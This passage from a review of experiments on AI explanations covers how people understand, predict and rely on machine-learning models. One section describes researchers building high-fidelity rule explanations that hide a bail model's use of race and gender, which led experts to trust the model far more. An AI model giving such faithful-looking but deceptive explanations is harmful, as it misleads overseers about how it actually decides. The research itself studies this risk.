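- Sixteen strongly preferred the rule lists and criticised their wording.

All three groups made more mistakes with the rule lists than with the paths, including the 38 people who preferred the rule lists. The groups are tentative, because this kind of program divides any set of answers into groups, and 49 people is a small sample.

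Other features of the design limit the comparison. The SHAP list always came first, so its results may reflect participants' lack of practice with the task. The paths and rule lists also described different trees and patients. Most importantly, participants rated whether they understood how the model would behave for another patient, but never had to predict its behavior. A global explanation should be most useful for making such predictions, since a path covers only one patient.

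### Predicting the model's output

A test of how well people predict a model's output needs several controls. If participants see an explanation for the same case they have to predict, it may reveal the model's prediction, as LIME does when it displays the predicted probability. If the model is usually right, participants can score well by giving the true answer without knowing anything about the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided both problems by explaining some cases and testing people on others, and by choosing cases so that the model was wrong half the time.

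The participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Neural networks classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward simulation test, participants studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual simulation test, participants saw a case with the model's output and predicted its output for an altered version of the case. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

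The researchers compared LIME scores with three other local explanations. Anchor gives a rule that is enough to produce the same output in most similar cases. A prototype is a known case that the model treats as similar. The decision-boundary method, a kind of counterfactual explanation, lists step-by-step edits that reverse the output. A fifth group saw all four explanations together. The table shows the change in correct predictions in percentage points, with significant changes in bold. The columns for reviews and records combine both tests, and the columns for new and altered cases combine both datasets.

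| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | New cases | Altered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| All four | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

LIME helped with income records, and prototypes helped with altered cases, but no method helped reliably in all the tests. The two clear results should be read with caution, because chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 comparisons. The study could also have missed useful gains, since the margins of error were around 8 to 13 points. It collected 2,166 predictions, but from only 39 test sessions. No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

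One test item shows why an accurate explanation may not help. The model rated a review that called a film "bittersweet" as positive, and Anchor gave that word as the reason. Participants then had to predict the model's rating after several words were changed, including "bittersweet", which became "teary". Anchor's rule applied only when "bittersweet" was present, so it gave them no basis for a prediction. The model rated the changed review as negative, and only 7 of 13 predictions made with an explanation were correct.

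Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. LIME and the combination were rated highest, but ratings did not predict correct answers. For film reviews, the estimated effect of a rating of 5 instead of 4 ranged from a 2.9 percentage point decrease in correct answers to a 5.2 point increase. A strong link between ratings and correct answers is therefore unlikely, but a weak one is possible.

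### Ranges instead of single counterfactuals

A later study, *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a different kind of counterfactual explanation would teach people more. A point counterfactual gives one set of changed values. For example, the AI would value a house at €50,000 less if its living area were 95 square metres. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 90 to 100 square metres, so it covers more of the model's behaviour. The study compared both with SHAP scores and with no explanation. Its 236 online participants estimated Dutch house prices with the help of a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

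In the first part of the experiment, participants estimated the prices of 20 houses while seeing the AI's prediction and an explanation. For the next 20, they saw only the houses' details and had to estimate both the price and the AI's prediction. For the last 30, they chose whether to submit their own estimate or leave the decision to the AI. The computer hid three of the ten features in half of these trials.

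In the first part, people who received interval counterfactuals estimated prices significantly better than those who received no explanation. SHAP scores and point counterfactuals had no significant effect. But participants could do well in this part by staying close to the AI's prediction, even if they didn't understand it. In the second part, which tested understanding more directly, no group was significantly better than any other at predicting the AI's output.

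The interval group also relied on the AI more often than the group without explanations when all ten features were visible. This difference disappeared when three features were hidden. All groups then chose the AI in more than half the trials, perhaps because people who lack information defer to it with or without an explanation. Comparisons between the three explanation types showed no significant differences, although Röber and colleagues describe interval explanations as superior. Their results support a benefit of intervals over no explanation for some tasks, but they don't support a ranking of the explanation types.

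### From single cases to the whole model

People might work out how a whole model behaves by seeing many local explanations. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested this with a random forest that used seven features to predict whether borrowers would default on a loan. A table showed participants 16 loan applications at a time. Based on SHAP scores, it marked values red if they raised the predicted risk and blue if they lowered it. Participants could load more applications or enter an invented one to see its prediction.

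Forty people took part by video call with a researcher, and 107 took part online without supervision. They rated their understanding of the model several times on a scale from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they believed they understood the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant they believed they also understood how the features interact. Between ratings, they wrote an explanation of the model, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw their results.

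| Rating given after | Video call | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the SHAP table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

SHAP scores increased perceived understanding at first, but people answered few of the questions correctly. They averaged 2.85 out of 8 on the video calls and 2.66 online, compared with 1.86 for guessing. After seeing their results, online participants rated their understanding lower than they had before receiving any explanation. Chromik and colleagues attribute this to the illusion of explanatory depth. People on the video calls spent more than twice as long exploring the table as online participants did, and many lowered their ratings as soon as they had to put their understanding into words.

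Six participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest why people were falsely confident. They understood individual predictions but could not judge how widely each pattern applied. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk and missed that gender also affected those predictions. A feature's SHAP score can change from one applicant to the next because features interact, so a pattern that holds for a few applicants may not hold for others.

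The study had no group that took the test without SHAP scores, so it cannot show whether people learned anything from them. People may also lower their ratings after any disappointing result, with or without an AI system. The low test scores are still good evidence that the earlier ratings were too high.

People can also underestimate how well they understand a model. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) explained a linear model that sorted university applicants into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. The model multiplied each feature by a fixed weight and added up the results. The 199 online participants used one of four interfaces or saw only a list of the 15 features. Some interfaces let them change an applicant's details and watch the decision change, while others showed a fixed set of applicants. Half of the interfaces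 also displayed a bar chart of how the weighted features added up to the decision.

A 12-question quiz tested whether people knew which features mattered, which changes would improve an applicant's chances, and what the model would decide. The researchers hid the names of three features and asked what effect those features had, to keep people from relying on common sense about good grades.

| Interface | Correct answers, out of 12 | Perceived understanding (1 to 7) | Extra time in minutes |
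|---|---|---|---|
| List of features only | 4.6 | 4.7 | – |
| Fixed applicants | 5.2 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| Fixed applicants with bar chart | 6.0 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Adjustable applicants | 6.9 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Adjustable applicants with bar chart | 7.5 | 5.4 | 7.1 |

People who could change the details answered about two more questions correctly and also rated their own understanding higher. Those who saw the bar chart answered about one more correctly but did not rate their understanding significantly higher. Cheng and colleagues suggest that seeing the calculation made people more aware of how complicated the model was.

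The advantage of the adjustable interfaces may be partly due to participants having access to them during the quiz. The researchers describe the recorded time as time spent using the interface to answer the quiz, so some participants may have entered a quiz applicant's details and read off the decision. Being able to look up decisions this way would be useful in practice, but it would not show that participants could predict the model's behaviour on their own. None of the interfaces affected self-reported trust. Some participants objected to a machine deciding who gets into university, and understanding the calculation better did not address that objection.

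### Rules that match the outputs but not the reasons

A global explanation saves people from having to generalise from single cases, but it usually only approximates a complex model. Researchers often judge an approximation by its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the model. An explanation with high fidelity may still not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect how the model arrives at its outputs. Suppose a model rates defendants as risky because of their ethnic group, and in the available records nearly everyone in that group has been in jail before and hardly anyone else has. A rule based on previous jail terms would match nearly all the model's outputs without mentioning ethnicity.

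Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, used this gap to mislead experts in law and criminal justice. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and one of its rules rated African American men who did not pay rent as risky. They then adapted a program that searches for short sets of rules with high fidelity, so that it excluded race and gender and favored features that experts would want to see, such as previous jail terms and failures to appear in court. The resulting rules looked like a reasonable bail policy.

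Experts were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model if they saw the misleading rules than if they saw the model's own rules. Both explanations were global sets of rules for the same model, so the difference in trust came from their content. Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved that an explanation can match every output of a model and still mislead people about the features it uses. Because they constructed their example on purpose, the experiment shows that such deception is possible but doesn't measure how often ordinary explanations mislead people by accident.

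Prediction tests could miss this problem, because someone who had learned the misleading rules would predict most of the bail model's outputs correctly and might seem to understand it well. To expose the error, a researcher would have to ask which features the model uses, or what it would do if the same defendant were of another race. The decision trees of Sivaprasad and colleagues do not raise this concern, because each tree was the model itself rather than an approximation of it.

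### How length and complexity affect understanding

Even a completely faithful global explanation can be too complicated to use. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments using a linear model. The model had either eight features or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Half the participants with a model could see its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and the other half saw only its predictions. The researchers made sure that both models gave the same rounded predictions for the ten ordinary apartments in the test, so only the presentation differed.

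In the first experiment, with 1,250 online participants, everyone given a model studied its predictions for ten apartments and then tried to predict its output for new ones. On average, people who saw two weights made the smallest errors and people who saw eight made the largest, with people who saw no weights in between. A second experiment, with 750 participants and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

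Two weights are easy to apply, but using eight means multiplying and adding eight numbers for every apartment. People without the weights could go by similar apartments they had already seen. The comparison between eight weights and the other conditions was not part of the original plan, but the result appeared in both experiments, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Seeing the model's weights also made people less likely to correct it when it badly overvalued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In a later experiment, this effect almost disappeared when people saw a note that the apartment was unusual. The researchers conclude that the weights probably distracted people from the apartment's details. If so, a complicated explanation can make it harder both to understand the model and to notice what is unusual about a case.

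Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, measured a model's complexity by the number of operations, such as comparisons and additions, that a person must perform to work out its output. Their 1,000 participants made more mistakes as this number rose, both when working out an output and when working out how a small change in the input would affect an output they already knew.

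The length of an explanation can differ from the number of steps needed to apply it. A reader has to use all eight weights of an eight-feature linear model for every case, but only the checks on one path of a decision tree. The largest heart-disease tree of Sivaprasad and colleagues sorts patients into 19 groups, but no patient needs more than five checks. A doctor could probably not remember the whole tree but might easily follow a diagram of it for one patient. The same tree written as a list of separate rules would be harder to use, because the doctor would have to search for the rule that applies. None of these experiments varied total length and the number of steps separately, so these claims about ease of use remain hypotheses.

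People are therefore most likely to learn more from a global explanation than from a local one when they need to predict other cases and can do so in a few steps. The two visible weights met both conditions, and people predicted the model's output better with them. Mr Bender's tree probably meets them too, because its four rules are short and cover patients whom his path does not. A doctor who only wants to check Mr Bender's own rating does not need the other three rules, which create more opportunities for mistakes.

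When a model needs many features for every prediction, people may predict its output less accurately from a complete explanation than from a set of examples. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that an interface for trying out new cases is more useful for such a model, if people have several extra minutes to use it.

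## Experiments on model metrics and perceived accuracy

People can decide how much to rely on a model without knowing how it works if they know how often it is right. They judge its accuracy from a stated figure, the correct and incorrect predictions they see, and how its explanations look. In experiments, each of these changed perceived accuracy or reliance, but often more or less than the evidence justified. The main experiments date from 2018 to 2020, and studies from 2025 and 2026 added other explanation types and tasks.

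### What a short trial and a single figure can show

A doctor who tries out a model on ten patients may see it get nine of them right, but that is weak evidence that the model is 90% accurate. If a model is right 70% of the time and its mistakes are independent of one another, its chance of getting at least nine of ten cases right is

10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15

The first term is the chance of exactly nine correct outputs, since any of the ten could be the miss, and the second is the chance of ten. About one in seven doctors who tried this model would therefore see an accuracy of 90% or more. A model that is 90% accurate can also start badly, getting seven or fewer right in 7% of such trials. With 20 patients instead of ten, the 70% model's chance of showing 90% or more falls to 3.5%.

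Developers often calculate a model's stated accuracy from hundreds or thousands of test cases, so luck affects it less. But the figure applies only to cases like those in the test, and it can hide a complete failure to detect a rare outcome. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a disease. Model A rates everyone as healthy, while model B checks for signs of the disease.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
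| Sick patients found | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 0 of 980 | 98 of 980 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 90% |

Model A is useless but has the higher accuracy. Only 16 of Model B's 114 warnings are right (14%), though a doctor might take its accuracy figure to mean that nine out of ten are. Two other metrics would reveal both problems: recall, the share of sick patients whom the model finds, and precision, the share of its warnings that are right. None of the experiments below tested whether people notice what a plain accuracy figure leaves out.

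### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested whether people still rely on a model's stated accuracy after seeing its results. For each case, online participants in the United States read about two people who had met at a speed-dating event and predicted whether one would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. After 20 cases, they saw how many they and the model had each got right, then did 20 more.

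In the first experiment, 1,994 people read that the model's accuracy in earlier tests was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or received no figure. The researchers had built four real models with these accuracies and chosen cases for which all four made the same predictions, so everyone saw the same advice, which was right 80% of the time. The table shows how much of the variation between participants the stated accuracy accounted for.

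| Measure | First 20 cases | After seeing the results |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to the model's prediction after disagreeing with it | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Final agreement with the model | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Self-reported trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

All of these effects were significant, but they were small at first and much smaller once people had seen the results. In the first 20 cases, people followed the model more often if its stated accuracy was 90% or 95%. Those who read 60% or 70% followed it about as often as those who saw no figure. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct prediction made no significant difference.

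A second experiment, with 757 people, used stated accuracies of 60% and 90% and more extreme results. When the model got only 11 of the first 20 cases right, the stated accuracy no longer had a significant effect. People had good reason to disregard a figure of 90%, because a model that accurate would get 11 or fewer right in only about 1 in 17,000 sets of 20 cases. When the model got all 20 right, however, people still followed it less if its stated accuracy was 60% than if it was 90%. Yet a 60% model would get a perfect score in only about 1 in 27,000 sets, so the perfect score was at least as strong evidence against the 60% figure as the score of 11 was against the 90% figure.

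This difference may not reflect a real asymmetry in how people think. The two halves of the experiment used different cases, and in a third experiment, with 1,042 people, the stated accuracy did have an effect after poor results when it was either 50% or 90%. That experiment also varied the observed accuracy while keeping the later cases the same, and people followed the model more after seeing better results, whatever the stated accuracy.

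Reliance in the first experiment rose after the results screen in every group, even among people who had expected 90% or 95% accuracy and saw 80%. Yin and colleagues suggest that people compared the model's score with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched the model, so the comparison favoured it for nearly everyone. This analysis was exploratory, and every group saw a results screen, so practice may also have contributed to the rise. If the researchers are right, a simple way to help people judge a model is to have them make their own predictions first and then show them both scores.

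The timing of a model's errors also affects trust. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, kept an image classifier's accuracy constant but placed its errors either early or late. Early errors lowered trust among people who knew the subject, and the bad impression lasted. Novices relied on the classifier too much because they could not recognise its errors. Observed accuracy helps only people who find out which outputs were wrong, and a doctor may have to wait ten years to learn whether a heart-disease prediction was right.

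### An accuracy statement or highlighted words

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) compared a model metric with a feature attribution. Online participants decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people paid to invent them. Without help, participants were right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. The AI system, a linear model that added up a weight for each word, was right 87% of the time.

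In each version of the experiment, 80 participants judged 20 reviews each. Some saw only the model's verdict on each review. Others also saw a statement that the model was about 87% accurate, highlights on the ten words with the largest weights, or two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake. Another group saw words highlighted at random.

| Shown with the verdict | Followed right verdicts | Followed wrong verdicts | Correct decisions |
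|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.1% | 60.0% | 61.9% |
| Random highlights | 74.5% | 65.9% | 69.3% |
| Similar reviews | 75.5% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| Highlights of the main words | 79.4% | 74.1% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy statement | 81.1% | 69.8% | 74.6% |

Highlighting the main words made people follow both right and wrong verdicts more often, by 14 percentage points each. It therefore made people rely on the model more without helping them recognise its mistakes. The accuracy statement made people follow right verdicts more often by 16 points and wrong ones by 10. The four-point difference between the two kinds of help on wrong verdicts could be chance, because the model was wrong about so few reviews that each figure for wrong verdicts comes from only about 200 decisions.

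More reliance improved decisions in this task because the model was far more accurate than the people. Anyone who had followed the model's every verdict would have been right 87% of the time, more than any group achieved. With a model that was worse than its users, the same increase in reliance would have made decisions worse. Random highlights also raised reliance significantly, much as empty explanations did in the nutrition app.

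Lai and Tan then gave other groups false accuracy figures for the same model. People followed 79.6% of the model's verdicts when told the true figure, 78.6% when told 70%, 76.9% when told 60% and 74.5% when told 50%. A model that is 50% accurate at choosing between two answers does no better than chance, but people told this figure still followed the model more often than people given no figure, who followed it 64.4% of the time. When the 50% statement added that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times", people followed only 66.8% of verdicts, which was not significantly more than with no figure. Many participants may therefore have taken any percentage as a sign of quality unless it was explained in terms they could picture.

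In the speed-dating experiment, by contrast, a low accuracy figure did not make participants rely on the model more. They had to make their own prediction before they saw the model's, and they probably had some confidence in their judgment of romance. People who cannot tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for disagreeing with a model's verdict. No experiment has tested this explanation by varying only how much people know.

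### The same model with a high or low stated accuracy

Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, tested every combination of two stated accuracy levels and three explanation types. They studied predictive process monitoring, in which a model uses records of a business process to predict how a current case will end. The 179 participants, who included students, researchers and online workers, decided whether to accept or reject four loan applications. A random forest trained partly on a Dutch lender's records assisted them. The model was 85% accurate, but one group was told 96% and the other 63%. The researchers call this "perceived accuracy", although they set the figure themselves and did not measure what participants believed.

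Participants decided on each of four applications twice, first after seeing the prediction and again after seeing an explanation. Two of the four predictions were wrong. In their first decisions, the low-accuracy group got an average of 2.30 applications right, significantly more than the high-accuracy group's 2.05. Both groups agreed with about 3.3 predictions. People shown the low accuracy figure therefore did not reject more predictions, but they seem to have been somewhat better at choosing which ones to reject.

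A warning that a model is often wrong might make people examine each case more closely. However, most of the difference came from the 27 people in the high-accuracy group who were assigned to counterfactual explanations and averaged only 1.70. Among participants assigned to the other two explanation types, the low-accuracy group's advantage was only about 0.05. The counterfactual subgroup may have been weaker by chance. The counterfactuals they had seen for earlier applications may also have confused them when they made their first decisions on later ones.

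Counterfactual explanations significantly improved decisions, but LIME scores and rules did not. The improvement was clearest in the low-accuracy group, where the average rose from 2.39 to 2.84 correct decisions out of four. That figure is hard to reconcile with another result. The same people agreed with an average of 3.48 of the four predictions, only two of which were right, so on average they must have made at least 1.48 wrong decisions and at most 2.52 correct ones. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the experiment is weak evidence that counterfactual explanations work better for a model with a low stated accuracy.

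### Accuracy judged by the look of explanations

People may also infer how accurate a model is from whether its reasons make sense. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 60 students and a simulated program that labelled photographs as cats or dogs. Participants reviewed 40 photographs, and the program labelled either 95% or 70% of them correctly. Some participants saw red boxes over distinctive features, such as the animal's ears or snout. Others saw boxes over the background or a plain patch of fur, and the rest saw no explanation.

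To measure perceived accuracy, the researchers asked participants how many of 50 new photographs the program would label correctly, and then asked them to estimate its accuracy as a percentage. On both measures, people who had seen meaningless boxes thought the program was less accurate than people who had seen no boxes did. People who had seen sensible boxes did not think it was more accurate than people who had seen none. Participants could easily see whether a label was right, so they had good evidence of the program's accuracy, but they still rated it lower when its explanations were meaningless.

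That reaction was mistaken for the photographs in the test, but it might be sensible elsewhere. An odd explanation can be faithful and point to failures on new kinds of cases, as it did for the classifier that relied on the word "Posting", even if it should not change anyone's estimate of accuracy on familiar cases.

A second study used a real system and found a different pattern. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) analysed data from 156 online participants who answered questions about cooking videos, such as whether someone had cut an orange on a plate. The AI system answered 16 of the 20 questions correctly. Its explanations marked the relevant parts of the video and scored the actions, objects and places it had detected there. For one group, the researchers replaced these explanations with ones from other questions.

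People who saw the wrong explanations agreed with the system less and made more mistakes than people who saw none, while those who saw the right ones agreed more and made fewer. Yet perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, whether measured by their predictions about 20 new questions or by their direct estimates. An effect as strong as the one on the students' predictions would very probably have shown up, because the groups were twice as large.

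The video participants saw the correct answer after every question, which may have kept their estimates of the system's accuracy close to the evidence. The wrong explanations could still affect individual answers by directing people to a part of the video where nothing relevant happened. If so, an explanation can reduce reliance on individual questions without changing how often people think the system is right. Researchers who measure reliance by perceived accuracy would miss this effect.

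Explanations in ordinary sentences have not clearly raised perceived accuracy either. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for managing diabetes, with an AI system whose suggestions were right just over three-quarters of the time. Each participant used one of six interfaces and rated the system's accuracy before and after. The table shows the average ratings for three of them.

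| Interface | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual explanations | 5.11 | 5.44 | 0.272 |
| Visual explanations | 5.33 | 5.61 | 0.166 |
| Confidence scores | 5.00 | 5.67 | 0.039 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the interface had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. By that standard, only confidence scores raised perceived accuracy. But each interface had just 18 users, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of text. With six tests, there is also about a one in four chance of getting at least one significant result by luck. The result therefore does not establish that confidence scores work better than text, or that text has no effect. In an experiment with clinicians, perceived accuracy differed by 17% between text and saliency maps. The ratings also do not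 show whether people's beliefs became more correct, because Chen and colleagues did not ask for an estimate that could be compared with the system's real accuracy.

### Confidence scores and feature attributions

Confidence scores can show people which outputs to doubt, but only if they are calibrated, meaning that the model is right in about 70% of the cases where its confidence score is 70%. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) compared such scores with SHAP charts. Online participants used census records to judge whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a model trained on the same kind of data.

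When shown confidence scores, participants followed the model more when its confidence was above 80% and less when it was below 60%. SHAP charts did not help people tell good advice from bad in this way. However, only nine people saw the SHAP charts, compared with 72 in the confidence experiment, so a useful effect of SHAP could have gone unnoticed.

Neither type of information made final decisions more accurate. Confidence scores can improve reliance without improving decisions. Suppose a model has 95% confidence in 60 of 100 cases and 70% confidence in the other 40, and that these scores are calibrated. It will be right in 57 of the first group and 28 of the second, or 85 in all. A doctor who is right 80% of the time could follow the model in the first group and use her own judgment in the second, which would give 57 + 32 = 89 correct decisions. But if she also finds the second group harder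 and is right in only 70% of those cases, she gets 57 + 28 = 85, the same as following the model every time. The scores help only if she has information about the difficult cases that the model lacks.

Later experiments suggest that confidence scores have limited influence when people have other information. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) showed people a model's confidence, stated accuracy and observed accuracy together. Confidence changed how accurate people believed the model to be, but stated and observed accuracy generally had more effect on whether they followed it. In a question-answering task in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to an AI system's answer.

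### Metrics or local explanations as a guide to trust

People can use an accuracy figure to judge whether a model is more accurate than they are, but not to identify which of its answers are wrong. A doctor with no other information should always follow a model that is 85% accurate if her own accuracy is lower, and never if it is higher. If she matched her reliance to the figure by following a random 85% of the model's yes-or-no ratings and reversing the rest, she would be right in only 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5% of cases.

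Local explanations could in principle expose a bad reason for a particular output, which an overall accuracy figure cannot do, but only if people can recognise a bad reason. Lai and Tan's participants did not know which words indicate a fake review, and highlighted words led them to follow the system's verdicts whether they were right or wrong. Participants in the video study could check an explanation by watching the marked part of the recording, and those given correct explanations made fewer mistakes than those given only the system's answers.

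The 2026 paper *AI, Take the Wheel* supports this, finding that explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. A stated accuracy figure is therefore the better basis for deciding whether to use a model at all, preferably written as "85 out of 100" and given with recall and precision. A local explanation is more useful for deciding whether to accept one of the model's outputs if the user can check the explanation against the case. If the user can't, a calibrated confidence score is safer.

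## Experiments on accepting right and wrong advice

Advice-taking experiments measure reliance directly by comparing people's decisions with both the AI's advice and the correct answer. In many of these experiments, explanations made people accept more advice, both right and wrong, without helping them tell the two apart. Most of the exceptions involved explanations that people could check against the case or their own knowledge. The largest experiments date from 2020 and 2021, and studies from 2025 and 2026 have not overturned their results.

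The experiments differ in when people see the advice. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) distinguishes a one-step workflow, in which people see the advice together with the case, from a two-step workflow, in which they first decide alone. With the two-step workflow, researchers can see who changed their mind. But it also makes everyone think before seeing the advice, which may itself reduce overreliance, so results from the two workflows are not directly comparable.

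### How total accuracy can hide overreliance

Most studies report how many final decisions were correct. When there are only two possible answers, anyone who rejects wrong advice is automatically right, so the score is

score = a × r + (1 − a) × w

where a is the AI's accuracy, r is the share of right advice that the person accepts, and w is the share of wrong advice that the person rejects. The table compares a trusting user with a more sceptical one.

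| | Trusting user | Sceptical user |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 90% | 80% |
| Rejects wrong advice | 30% | 55% |
| Score with a 50%-accurate AI | 60% | 67.5% |
| Score with a 70%-accurate AI | 72% | 72.5% |
| Score with an 84%-accurate AI | 80.4% | 76% |

With the 70%-accurate AI, the two scores are almost the same, although the trusting user accepts 70% of the wrong advice and the sceptical user only 45%. A researcher who looked only at the scores would miss this difference. With the 84%-accurate AI, the trusting user scores higher because there is less wrong advice to catch. At that accuracy, a person who accepts one percentage point less of the right advice has to reject 5.25 points more of the wrong advice to keep the same score.

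An explanation can also improve decisions simply by persuading people to accept more of the AI's advice. If it raises acceptance of right and wrong advice by the same amount d, the score in the formula changes by (2a − 1) × d, which is positive whenever the AI is right more than half the time. In Lai and Tan's experiment with fake hotel reviews, highlighting the main words raised both kinds of acceptance by about 14 points, and the AI was 87% accurate. The formula gives an expected gain of 0.74 × 14, or about 10.4 points, and the actual gain was 10.6. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from people following a good model more often.

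A better measure of discrimination is the share of right advice accepted minus the share of wrong advice accepted. This gap is 20 points for the trusting user and 35 for the sceptical one. In Lai and Tan's experiment, it was 5.1 points without an explanation and 5.3 with the highlights.

### Explanations and confidence scores with an equally accurate AI

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies had reported that explanations improved decisions in tasks where people would have done even better by always following the AI's advice. Their examples include the hotel review task, estimating people's incomes and judging the nutrition of a dish from a photograph.

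| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Income | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |

They therefore set a higher standard, complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. To make this possible, they chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Online workers in the United States classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 multiple-choice questions from preparation material for the US law school admission test. The AI, a neural network for processing text, was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and analysed around 100 in each condition.

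Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, LIME highlighted the most influential words. For the law school questions, the researchers found no program that could write reasonable explanations, so one of them wrote arguments of up to two sentences. The arguments for wrong options had the same tone and about the same length as those for correct ones.

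For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answers and confidence scores, and 88% when they also saw highlights. Given the spread of the scores, highlights are unlikely to have improved accuracy by more than about one percentage point. In the other two tasks, people with the AI's help also outperformed the AI and unaided people, and explanations again made no significant improvement.

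This small net effect combined two opposite ones. For beer reviews and law school questions, explaining only the AI's own answer improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. But for book reviews, these explanations improved decisions on wrong advice by 5% compared with confidence scores alone. The researchers' summary, that explanations increased acceptance whether or not the AI was right, therefore fits the beer and law school tasks better than the book task.

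They suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on the AI less. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results. The AI also made only eight mistakes in each set of 50 reviews, so a few unusual reviews could have produced the difference.

Confidence scores were hard to improve on because they already showed where most of the AI's mistakes were. The AI was right on 24 out of 25 beer reviews in the half where its confidence was highest, and on 18 out of 25 in the other half. Someone who followed the AI in the confident half and judged the other half alone, with the usual 82% accuracy, would be right on 89% of the reviews, the same share as the group that saw only confidence scores. This assumes that the low-confidence reviews were no harder for people than the rest.

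The researchers also tried to use this pattern in adaptive explanations. When the AI's confidence was low, the system highlighted words supporting both possible answers. When it was high, the system highlighted only words supporting the AI's answer. People agreed with the AI less often in low-confidence cases, as intended, but their decisions did not become significantly more accurate. Doubting the AI's answer helps only if the person can then find a better one. This matters most for the law school questions, where a person who rejected one of the four options still had to choose the right one from the other three.

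*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) compared people who had no AI help, an AI's prediction, or a prediction with an explanation, and found a similar pattern. Predictions tended to improve decisions. People could partly tell when the AI was right, but explanations did not significantly affect this ability.

### Tasks people know well or poorly

People may need some knowledge of a subject before an explanation can help them judge advice about it. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared four types of explanation, and no explanation, in two tasks. In one, 782 participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 predicted whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about the first task. Participants made their own prediction in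 each of 32 cases, saw a machine-learning model's prediction, and then made a final prediction.

The explanations were:

- feature importance, which showed how much each input mattered to the model
- feature contribution, which showed how each input had pushed a particular prediction one way or the other
- nearest neighbours, which showed similar known cases
- counterfactual explanations

*Are Explanations Helpful?* judged each type of explanation by whether it improved people's understanding of the model, helped them recognise when the model was uncertain, and helped them match their trust to the model's correctness. Feature contribution met more of these criteria than the other types when people predicted reoffending. Counterfactual explanations did not seem to help people match their trust to the model's correctness, although they are supposed to resemble the way people explain decisions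 to each other. In the forest task, many of the explanations met none of the three criteria.

A 2022 extension, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, added a third experiment and a more complex model. Feature contribution explanations still met more of the criteria than other types did when people knew more about the task.

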